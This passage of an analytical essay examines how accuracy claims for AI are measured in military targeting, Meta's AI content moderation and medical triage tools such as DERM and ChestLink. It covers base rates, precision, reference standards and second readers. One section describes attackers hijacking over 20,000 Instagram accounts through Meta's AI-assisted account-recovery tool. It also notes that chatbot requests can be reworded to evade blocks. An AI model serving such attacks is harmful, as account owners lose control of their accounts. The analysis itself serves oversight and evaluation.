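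Lavender's reported results imply a false-positive rate of about 0.16 percent, almost the same as the worse of SKYNET's two rates, if it scored all 2.3 million people in Gaza and wrongly listed 3,700. An army could describe either system as wrong about fewer than one innocent person in 500. Yet 90 percent of Lavender's flags would be right, compared with 1 percent of SKYNET's, because militants made up a far larger share of Gaza's population than of Pakistan's.

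The SKYNET figures may also be unreliable. In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, published by Ars Technica in 2016, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup explained that the NSA had only seven known couriers to train and test the software on. With so few cases, the 50 percent miss rate is only a rough estimate.

Their headline went further than the evidence. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pointed out that nobody outside the government knew what the NSA did with the results. It put the number of people American drones had killed in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below 99,000, so the military was evidently not attacking everyone the software flagged. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* noted that the Guardian writer Martin Robbins had disputed parts of the early coverage. The calculation shows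 that such flags would be a terrible list of people to kill, though they might be a reasonable list of people to investigate if analysts actually did so.

### Older systems outside their test conditions

A targeting system can also fail because the battlefield differs from the test. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program's first data came from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021). When the Air Force gave the program images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 percent of the time.

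The 90 percent in that headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not the result of a test. Simpson blamed the training data and said the program "was confidently wrong," Air Force Times reports. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would have sent very few of these answers, although most were wrong.

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets in images. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Image recognition has since improved a great deal, so these figures are a poor guide to the current system.

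Manson's report about the reviewers may be less outdated. One targeting specialist said that with Maven he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The software was less accurate than the people checking it, and it mainly made them work faster.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot crews were supposed to supervise the system, but a Defense Science Board investigation found that its operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust it.

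The investigation also counted nine engagements with enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is a false-alarm rate of about 0.005 percent, lower than either SKYNET figure. But two of the eleven targets that Patriots fired at were friendly aircraft, so only 82 percent were enemy missiles. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which that percentage would have been much higher at the same false-alarm rate. Patriot crews had a stronger excuse for not checking their targets than the officers using Lavender did, because a crew that waits too long to fire at a real missile may be dead within seconds, while officers have more time to check a suspected junior militant who is asleep at home.

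### Targeting in 2025 and 2026

The American armed forces still say that people must check what AI proposes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes a general as saying that software was producing more plans, faster, but that "for the foreseeable future" people would still need to check whether the plans were workable.

Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee that they have enough time to review each target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* observes that the United States had never before in its modern history carried out precision strikes at the rate seen in the joint US and Israeli operations in Iran, and that AI seems to have made this possible. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by the technology news site The Decoder, reported that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days and warned that the mechanisms for human review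 of lethal decisions were underfunded. If 1 percent of those targets were wrong, that would be more than 30 mistaken strikes in a few days. The actual error rate cannot be determined from strike counts alone.

One strike hit a school. American investigators thought that US forces were probably responsible, and The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. The failure involved the old databases that feed the targeting process. Better image recognition might not have prevented it, because software can locate a building correctly and still have the wrong information about who uses it. A reviewer with the same outdated entry could make the same mistake, and evaluators who used that entry as their reference standard would count the target as correct.

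Some targeting specialists want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This is a sensible use of automation because it directs reviewers' attention to conflicting evidence, but it depends on someone having the time and authority to stop the strike. People who study civilian deaths afterwards could also help correct the process, but Hegseth has made deep cuts to the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was set up to do that kind of work.

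## Content moderation: how "fewer mistakes than humans" was measured

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes far more about its mistakes than any army does. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which Meta posted on 19 March, sets out the condition for giving its reviewers' work to AI. The company will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the new systems have consistently beaten the existing ones "in all of our tests". People will still write the rules, measure performance and make the hardest decisions, including the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

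The new systems use large language models. Meta says these follow context, slang and regional code words better than its older classifiers, which learned to sort posts from labelled examples. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) reports that, in early results, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with an error rate more than 60 percent lower. It also found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.

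The 60 percent figure applies only to sexual solicitation. By the summer Meta was saying that, on average, its systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. The average is more relevant to replacing reviewers in general, and it is a much smaller improvement.

### Half of the reviewers' work

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers. Summaries of the story disagree about when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives the year as 2025. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives it as 2026 and attributes the figure to four people with knowledge of the matter. 2026 is much more likely, because in December 2025 Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter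 2025* (2025) still described the newer models as in testing, with a transition to follow "over the next few years".

The sites also disagree about what the target of 90 percent by the end of 2026 covers. Social Media Today (2026) took it to cover virtually all decisions about posts and ads, but heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) limits it to certain types of content, as does the Chinese report. Even the narrower target is ambitious, given that Meta promised in March to take its time. Meta has not published a list of the tests its systems had passed by June.

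The Financial Times's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to the quality of the decisions. It had said in March that it would rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that thousands of contractors review content for Meta and that the company did not say how many it would cut.

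In May Meta laid off about 10 percent of its own workforce. Arise TV's *Meta's AI workforce revolution falters as Zuckerberg scraps second layoff wave*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, reports that Mark Zuckerberg cancelled a second round of layoffs hours before the first. Meta had considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent and giving their work to AI agents. It dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not perform as expected, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Because the plan covered the whole company, its failure is weak evidence about the moderation models. But it suggests that managers planned cuts before they knew whether AI could do the work, although Meta had promised to establish this first for moderation.

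In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation had become "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré's summary of their account, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. The employees said the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly took down posts. They also said users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Meta denied any political bias, repeated its 13 and 10 percent figures, and said that users could appeal.

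The takedown count represents a sixfold increase in pace, but it is weak evidence because it depends on which cases reach the group and does not show how many of the bans were wrong. Meta's own figures for the same period look fairly good. Its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram for the first half of 2026. Precision therefore held steady on Facebook and rose on Instagram while AI was taking over much of the work.

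The staff could still be right. They complained about how nuanced posts were moderated, particularly outside English, and about how hard it had become to get a mistake corrected. If nuanced posts are a small share of removals, more errors among them would barely change a global average. Precision also does not measure how easily users can get mistakes corrected.

### Who decides what was a mistake

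To estimate precision, Meta has people label each item in samples of removed content as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that the labellers make mistakes, so two people may check an item, with a third to break ties. If each labeller is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But labellers who learned the same guidelines will often misread a post in the same way, in which case a third opinion doesn't help.

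Changes in labelling can greatly affect Meta's figures. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that were of nudity or sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the amount only "appeared to increase" because the company had improved its reviewers' training and workflow, so reviewers were labelling the same kind of material differently. A comparison between AI and humans can still be valid after such a change if the same people label both sets of decisions, but Meta has not published enough about its tests for anyone else to check whether they do.

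The models were also trained on appeal decisions made by the human reviewers they are replacing, according to heise online. If reviewers regularly mistake an insult in some dialect for a threat, a model trained on their decisions will make the same mistake, and labellers with the same training as the reviewers will mark it correct. They would mark a better model wrong for recognising the insult.

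Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If it treats their answers as correct, "13 percent fewer mistakes" means that the AI agrees with the experts more often than ordinary reviewers do. This is a useful result, since an ordinary reviewer may have seconds to decide and the expert presumably has longer. But like Doctronic's 99.2 percent, the figure measures agreement, so it cannot show that the AI is better than the experts.

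Meta said in March that it had also started using AI to help measure how much violating content people see, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. The models may well have done so, but if similar models both search for nudity and estimate how much is left, any nudity that both miss will stay up and be left out of the estimate.

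### What the averages leave out

The rate of mistakes can fall without an equally large drop in the number of people who wrongly lose a post. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, and "mistakes" means the share of removals that are wrong. Meta's two claims would then work out as follows.

| | Reviewers | AI, on the sexual solicitation claim | AI, on the average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
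| Correct removals | 900 | 1,800 | 990 |
| Wrong removals | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 10% | 4% | 8.7% |

Because the AI removes more posts, a 60 percent lower error rate means only 25 percent fewer wrong removals, and a 13 percent lower rate means 6 percent fewer. Meta has not said whether its 13 percent figure is a drop in the error rate or in the number of wrong removals, so the number may have fallen by 13 percent instead of 6.

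An average can also improve while some kinds of decisions get worse. Suppose that reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 about scams and 200 about political speech. If AI cuts the scam mistakes to 560 but raises the political speech mistakes to 310, the total falls 13 percent, to 870, even though people who post about politics face 55 percent more mistakes.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company removes hundreds of millions of items of spam from Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so it would be wrong to apply the precision of one to the other. Meta therefore measures precision separately for different types of violation when it counts its wrong removals. But Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* gives only the aggregate precision across policies, so users can't see the precision for each type, which they would most want to know. If Meta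 removed 300 million spam posts with 95 percent precision and 8 million violent posts with 60 percent precision, the aggregate would be 94 percent, even though 40 percent of the removals for violence were wrong.

A global accuracy figure can also hide poor performance in individual languages. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre system may help speakers of a language that had almost no moderation before, but the coverage figure doesn't measure accuracy. If a language accounts for 1 percent of removals and its error rate rises from 10 to 50 percent, global precision falls by only 0.4 points.

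The figures also don't reflect how serious a mistake is. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells two cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers until Meta accused her of fraud and rejected her appeal. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, had her accounts seized by hackers and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. Meta defines precision as a share of removed content, so it is unclear whether a deleted account counts at all. If it does, it probably counts the same as a deleted comment, even when the owner's business depended on it.

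Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, these cases suggest that the systems the new AI had to beat were not very accurate, but they are not evidence against the new AI itself.

Meta had said much the same in January 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that it would remove less content, partly because it was making too many mistakes. In December 2024 it had removed millions of items a day, and Kaplan wrote that "one to two out of every 10" of those actions may have been wrong. Since then Meta has also described its errors as a share of everything that people post. In the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content, in a quarter when people produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items. Even at a tenth of that rate, Meta would wrongly remove 10 million out of every 100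 billion items, and cutting those mistakes by 13 percent would leave 8.7 million.

A company can also make fewer mistakes by removing less. Meta said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by roughly half between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that the company did not explain how it calculated this. Over the same months, spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million. A company that removes half as much will make about half as many wrong removals, even if it judges posts no better than before. Removing less may be a good choice, and Meta was open about wanting to allow more speech, but it does not make moderation more accurate.

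### What outsiders can check

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated moderation in their public reports. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official EU language. The error rate for a language such as Maltese or Estonian can't be seen in a global average.

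The Act gives platforms considerable leeway to define an error. A platform that counts only the decisions it later reversed will report a low error rate, because most people never complain. Article 15 does not require a comparable error rate for human reviewers, so readers cannot use the reports to confirm that AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect their data for a common template, which makes the layout more consistent, but they still have no shared definition of a wrong decision.

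Researchers have concentrated on a database the Act created, where platforms must explain each moderation decision. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 156 million entries in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). Platforms reported automating most decisions, except for X, formerly Twitter, which reported no automation. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared 353 million entries with the platforms' own reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the most inconsistent.

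Neither study could measure accuracy, because an entry records why a platform acted, not whether the decision was right. But if platforms cannot agree on which decisions were automated, comparing their automated systems' error rates is of little use. Both studies cover only the first months of the database, and reporting may have improved since.

Article 20 may help individual users more. It lets people in the EU challenge a removal or ban, and forbids platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. Constantin describes Hanson's rejected appeal as automated. If so, Meta seems to have broken the Act, since the Hansons run their business from Portugal. The European Commission had already preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the rules on appeals, because users could not explain their side or submit evidence.

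The Oversight Board is better placed to examine the new systems. Meta created and funds the Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions and is independent of the company. In March, Aswad, Carozza and the Board's two other co-chairs responded to the AI plan in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They thought the plan could reduce wrongful removals, help speakers of neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the most harmful material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and might not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They urged Meta to publish its test results, showing how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

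The co-chairs wanted independent oversight "regardless of whether content moderation is conducted by people or by artificial intelligence". They did not ask Meta to keep a human decision on each post, so their position is close to that of people who favor overseeing the system as a whole.

In October the Oversight Board began a study of how companies should use language models for moderation. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the study will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. No outside researcher has had this much access, but because it is confidential, readers may have to take some of the findings on trust. The Board also asked the public how language models compare with the existing classifiers and reviewers, months after Meta had begun advertising its own answer.

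In one reply, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that tracks online antisemitism, described an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which an ordinary emoji stands for Jews. The example shows why context matters, but CyberWell did not report how often Meta's new models miss such posts.

### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

Platforms have reduced human review abruptly once before. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices, YouTube announced that it would let automated systems remove more videos without a reviewer checking them first. Readers can compare YouTube's published figures for the quarter in which the change began with those for the first full quarter after it.

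| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals nearly doubled and restorations roughly quadrupled. Uploaders appealed about 3 percent of removals in both quarters, so successful appeals did not rise because people were readier to appeal. YouTube was very likely making more mistakes. The number of mistakes is unknown because uploaders who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

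YouTube made some of these mistakes by choice, because it accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety in order to miss fewer violations. Removals in those areas more than tripled. The experiment therefore combines two changes, fewer reviewers and a lower threshold for removal. Their effects are hard to separate because reviewers had been sorting the system's flags. Without them, YouTube had to either remove flagged videos that nobody had checked or leave up some that were dangerous. It limited the damage by generally not issuing strikes, penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed.

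In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back. He said machines could not be as precise as people, and that YouTube had preferred to err on the side of protecting its users.

Facebook also lost reviewers that spring, and in one area it made the opposite kind of error. It acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-harm between April and June, down from 1.7 million in the previous quarter, and blamed the drop on the shortage of reviewers. Some posts that users reported never reached a person, and Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found this was still true three years later.

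Language models now outperform the classifiers of 2020, so these figures don't show how many mistakes today's systems make. YouTube's experience is still relevant to the March rule because a system may perform well when reviewers check its flags and much worse when it acts on them without review. Meta's tests therefore need to measure the AI in the role it will have after the reviewers leave.

### One failure, repeated

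Test scores are least informative when someone is trying to beat the system. A test measures average performance on a fixed set of cases, but a scammer can look for the cases the system gets wrong and use only those.

Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of scam advertisements in a test, and each new version of an advertisement has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through. A scammer who tries 100 versions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, and one who tries 300 has a 95 percent chance. The scammer can then post the successful version 10,000 times. If other scammers post 10,000 ordinary scam advertisements and the filter catches 9,900 of them, it has stopped just under half of the 20,000 total, even though its score on the original test is still 99 percent.

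Human inconsistency, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein count as a defect, has some value in content moderation because a trick that fools one reviewer may not fool the next. A consistent system accepts the same trick every time. Once engineers discover the trick, they can block every copy at once, so the damage depends mostly on how long the discovery takes.

Meta argues that AI suits areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as scams and drug sales. This is reasonable if the company can update its models faster than it can retrain thousands of contractors. In a broader test, one of its systems reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7 percent. This is better evidence than a score on old examples because the scammers were still active during the test.

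In 2025, Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. The 92 percent is easy to misread because it is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, which excludes scams that nobody caught.

The same fault can recur even when no one is trying to exploit it. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of Meta's wrong removals for what the company called "a very brief period".

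In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted account-recovery tool. Meta told the Attorney General of Maine that the incident affected 20,225 accounts. SecurityWeek reports that the true number could be lower, because Meta may have counted some owners who were recovering their own accounts. Constantin gives 34,000 without explaining the difference. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's top enlisted member. Meta's filing dates the incident to 17 April, but the company did not identify the fault until 31 May, 44 days later.

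Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* quotes Meta's explanation that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". According to the company, separate code failed to confirm that the person asking for access owned the account. Social Media Today instead argued that people can phrase a request in so many ways that nobody can block every harmful one. This is a serious weakness of chatbots, but if Meta's explanation is right, it did not cause this incident, because a working ownership check would have stopped the attackers whatever they typed.

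Meta's explanation may be correct, and if so, an accuracy figure for the AI would have revealed little about the problem. The tool could have interpreted every request correctly and still given thousands of accounts to the wrong people. A test has to cover everything between the request and its result, including the ordinary software around the model, and it needs testers who try to break in. When Meta launched its support assistant in March, it said it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems. After the attack, it disabled the recovery tool and promised to fix the check before bringing it back.

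A human support agent might have wondered why a stranger wanted the Obama White House account, although attackers can fool people too. In July 2020, attackers deceived Twitter employees and used the company's internal tools to target about 130 prominent accounts. Twitter noticed within hours because the attackers posted a bitcoin scam from some of those accounts, while the Instagram fault went unnoticed for six weeks.

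## Medical triage and prescribing: withdrawing the second reader

Doctors often learn later whether they were right, from a biopsy result or a cancer missed on a scan. That gives medicine a better reference standard than an army or a social media company usually has. England relied partly on such evidence when it let a machine rule out skin cancer without a specialist checking. Utah plans to remove a similar check on prescriptions, but so far it has mostly measured whether doctors agree with the machine.

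### From compulsory second read to autonomous use

NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to use, reports that dermatologists in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60 percent are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6 percent of those turn out to be cancer. When reviewers last counted, England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 vacant posts.

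DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, sorts these urgent cases. A nurse or assistant photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM assigns the lesion to one of several types, choosing the more dangerous type if it has features of two. A dermatologist reviews every lesion DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. The argument about DERM is therefore about its benign labels, which are usually the safest decisions to stop reviewing when a condition is rare.

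At first a dermatologist had to check each DERM clearance, in what the NHS calls a second read. NICE's committee was cautious about ending this, and its draft guidance recommended only more research. Several parties challenged the draft, and a panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for judging early technologies. The panel gave procedural reasons and relied on the accuracy evidence the committee had already discussed. In 2025 NICE recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more data.

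NHS England's December 2025 advice, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, suggests that a hospital consider second reads when it first introduces DERM, and says the hospital can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". The advice doesn't give a number of cases or an error rate that would justify such confidence, and a hospital could meet this condition by showing that its staff take good photographs.

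### Two missed melanomas per thousand

The main figure in DERM's favour is a negative predictive value of 99.8 percent for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, compared with 98.9 percent for dermatologists. Both figures are high partly because only 835 of the 33,693 lesions, or 2.5 percent, were melanomas. Someone who called every lesion benign would be right 97.5 percent of the time.

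| | Negative predictive value | Missed melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions |
|---|---|---|
| DERM | 99.8% | 2 |
| Dermatologists | 98.9% | 11 |
| Calling every lesion benign | 97.5% | 25 |

On these figures, dermatologists miss more than five times as many melanomas per lesion cleared as DERM does. The comparison uses the same base rate for both, because a doctor who sees a smaller share of melanomas will have a higher negative predictive value without being better at diagnosis. An analyst calculates the dermatologists' negative predictive value from their sensitivity and specificity, assuming that 2.5 percent of their lesions are melanomas.

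Matching cannot correct for a poor estimate of the dermatologists' sensitivity, and 98.9 percent looks too low. If dermatologists cleared 70 percent of those 33,693 lesions and missed 11 melanomas per 1,000 cleared, they would miss about 260 of the 835, or nearly a third. NICE examined two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists directly, and neither found that dermatologists missed anywhere near that share. The last column of the next table applies the same 2.5 percent base rate to their results.

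| Study and assessor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003: DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% | 2.3 |
| DERM-003: dermatologists, face to face | 93.8% | 77.4% | 2.0 |
| DERM-005: DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% | 2.1 |
| DERM-005: dermatologists, from photographs | 97.0% | 71.9% | 1.1 |

DERM performs about as well in these studies as in the headline comparison, but the dermatologists perform far better than they did there, so DERM's lead disappears or reverses. These studies count all skin cancers, and dermatologists may find melanoma harder to detect than the other types. DERM-003 may also overstate the dermatologists' accuracy, because it treated one dermatologist's opinion as the correct answer for lesions that weren't biopsied. Even so, melanoma would have to be much harder to detect than other skin cancers to explain the difference between 2 missed cases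 per 1,000 and 11.

NICE concluded more modestly that there is no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent, and the range for DERM's sensitivity in DERM-005 was 84.7 to 98.1 percent. This evidence is a reasonable basis for cautious use, but it doesn't support the claim that patients are safer with DERM than with a dermatologist.

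The number of missed cancers also depends on how many people DERM clears. NHS England expects it to discharge around 30 percent of cases, which would be 195,000 of the 650,000 people referred in 2023/24. At 2 missed melanomas per 1,000 people cleared, about 390 of them would have a melanoma. Dermatologists would also miss some of these melanomas, and they would take longer to see everybody. That year, 120,000 people waited more than the standard 28 days for an answer.

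The estimates depend on knowing what happened to the patients. Skin Analytics had data on 85,955 lesions in NHS use, but only 27,747 came from a recent version of DERM and had final outcomes usable for calculating sensitivity. A melanoma in a discharged patient looks like a correct clearance until a doctor finds it. Second readers find some of these melanomas, so a hospital that stops second reads needs another way to find them, such as matching its discharged patients against the national cancer registry a year or two later.

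### What second readers add, and what they cost

NICE's reviewers estimated that a second read could raise DERM's sensitivity from 95 to about 98 percent. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40 to 50 percent of the cases DERM would have discharged. Combined, these figures give only a rough picture of a second reader's daily work, because they come from different studies.

Among 10,000 urgent lesions that include 600 cancers, DERM alone would miss 30 cancers and clear roughly 6,800 lesions, assuming a specificity of 72 percent. Second readers would reduce the missed cancers to 12. To find those 18 additional cancers, they would send between 2,700 and 3,400 lesions back to a dermatologist, or 150 to 190 for each cancer found.

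NICE lists DERM's price as £30 a referral, plus £17 if the company's own dermatologist does a second read. Second reads of all 6,800 clearances would cost about £116,000, or £6,400 for each extra cancer found, excluding the cost of the thousands of extra assessments. That may still be good value, but it depends heavily on how many of the 18 cancers are melanomas, which NICE does not report. Most skin cancers are basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely kill.

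Most of a hospital's financial return from DERM depends on dropping the second read. In this example, about 6,800 lesions leave the urgent pathway without a second read, compared with about 3,700 with one. NICE's reviewers estimated that autonomous use could roughly halve referrals to a dermatologist among eligible lesions. But a good photograph-based service without AI also reduces face-to-face appointments, and NICE was unsure whether DERM would save money compared with such a service.

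General practice may benefit less, or end up worse off. DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion and two of pre-cancer. A dermatologist who finds psoriasis instead of cancer can suggest treatment, but a patient whom DERM discharges may go back to the GP or join the non-urgent queue without a diagnosis. Some of the hospital's saving then becomes work for others, and an evaluation that counts only urgent appointments won't include that work.

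The second readers' record also shows that agreement with doctors can be a misleading measure of accuracy. The readers accepted only 50 to 60 percent of DERM's clearances, although in the example more than 99 percent of them were right, meaning the patient did not have cancer. A manager who judged DERM by its agreement with doctors would have scrapped it. The doctors may have had good reasons, since a lesion can need treatment without being cancer, but they were probably also reluctant to clear a stranger's mole from a photograph.

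### Why the second read stayed for black and brown skin

NHS England recommends a second read for every patient with black or brown skin throughout the three years. DERM's results in these patients look good so far, with no missed cancers in the company's recent data, but skin cancer is rare in this group. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5 percent of UK skin cancer diagnoses. One of the two studies in the table above included no one with black skin, and only 1 percent of people in the other had black skin.

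If this group had included 20 cancers and DERM had flagged every one, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86 percent. The overall accuracy figure doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because these patients are too small a share of the total to change it much.

It is unclear whether the second read protects patients with black and brown skin. Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians are also less accurate on these patients and more often send them to slow, non-urgent queues. If that is true, the policy relies on human reviewers for the patients they assess least accurately. A second read is still sensible while the evidence is this thin, since two fallible readers may catch different cancers and the readers' decisions produce data. But the NHS should measure whether these reviewers find anything rather than assume they do.

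### Mammograms with one reader fewer

Much stronger evidence for replacing a second reader comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. This reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

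The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, include interval cancers, the cases that matter most when removing a reader. Doctors diagnose these cancers between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
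| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The drop in interval cancers could easily be chance, since the true effect might lie anywhere from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers aimed to show only that AI was not more than 20 percent worse, and they did. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused trouble if left undetected.

The trial is valuable because it compared two complete ways of working, rather than a machine against a single doctor, and then followed participants to see who got cancer. Its results apply to one AI product used by experienced Swedish radiologists. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial can't show what happens without one. It also doesn't show whether those radiologists will stay as good after years of reading with AI.

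### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Since 2022, European rules have allowed ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest. Warren Gefter argued against autonomous reading in the RSNA debate but accepted this use.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the AI tool ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1 percent, while the hospitals' original reports had caught about 72 percent. ChestLink missed one of the 617 patients with a critical finding.

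ChestLink achieved this by flagging nearly every X-ray. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, along with 10 abnormal ones, so 1 in 13 of its clearances was wrong. That rate was high largely because 72 percent of these patients had something abnormal on their X-ray. If only 20 percent had, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce an error in about 1 of every 125 clearances, and ChestLink would clear about 23 percent of all X-rays instead of 9 percent. It would therefore be better suited to a family doctor's patients than to those on a hospital ward, although milder abnormalities might be harder to spot.

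ChestLink is easier to trust than a system that claims to read everything because its maker set the threshold to keep missed cases rare, giving up most of the possible savings. A hospital under pressure to save more could ask for a looser threshold, which would need a new test.

### The sepsis model outside its developer's hands

Andrew Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that Epic's sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than the company had reported. The model's negative predictive value in their study was 95 percent, but about 7 percent of the hospital stays involved sepsis, so a model that never raised an alarm would have scored about 93 percent.

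Epic's sepsis model raised alarms for 18 percent of hospital stays, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case. A hospital that treated the absence of an alarm as a clearance would have missed two thirds of its sepsis cases while reporting that 95 percent of its clearances were correct. Many hospitals had bought this version before anyone outside the company published a large test of it. Epic has since revised the model, so these results are not a guide to what hospitals use now.

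### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

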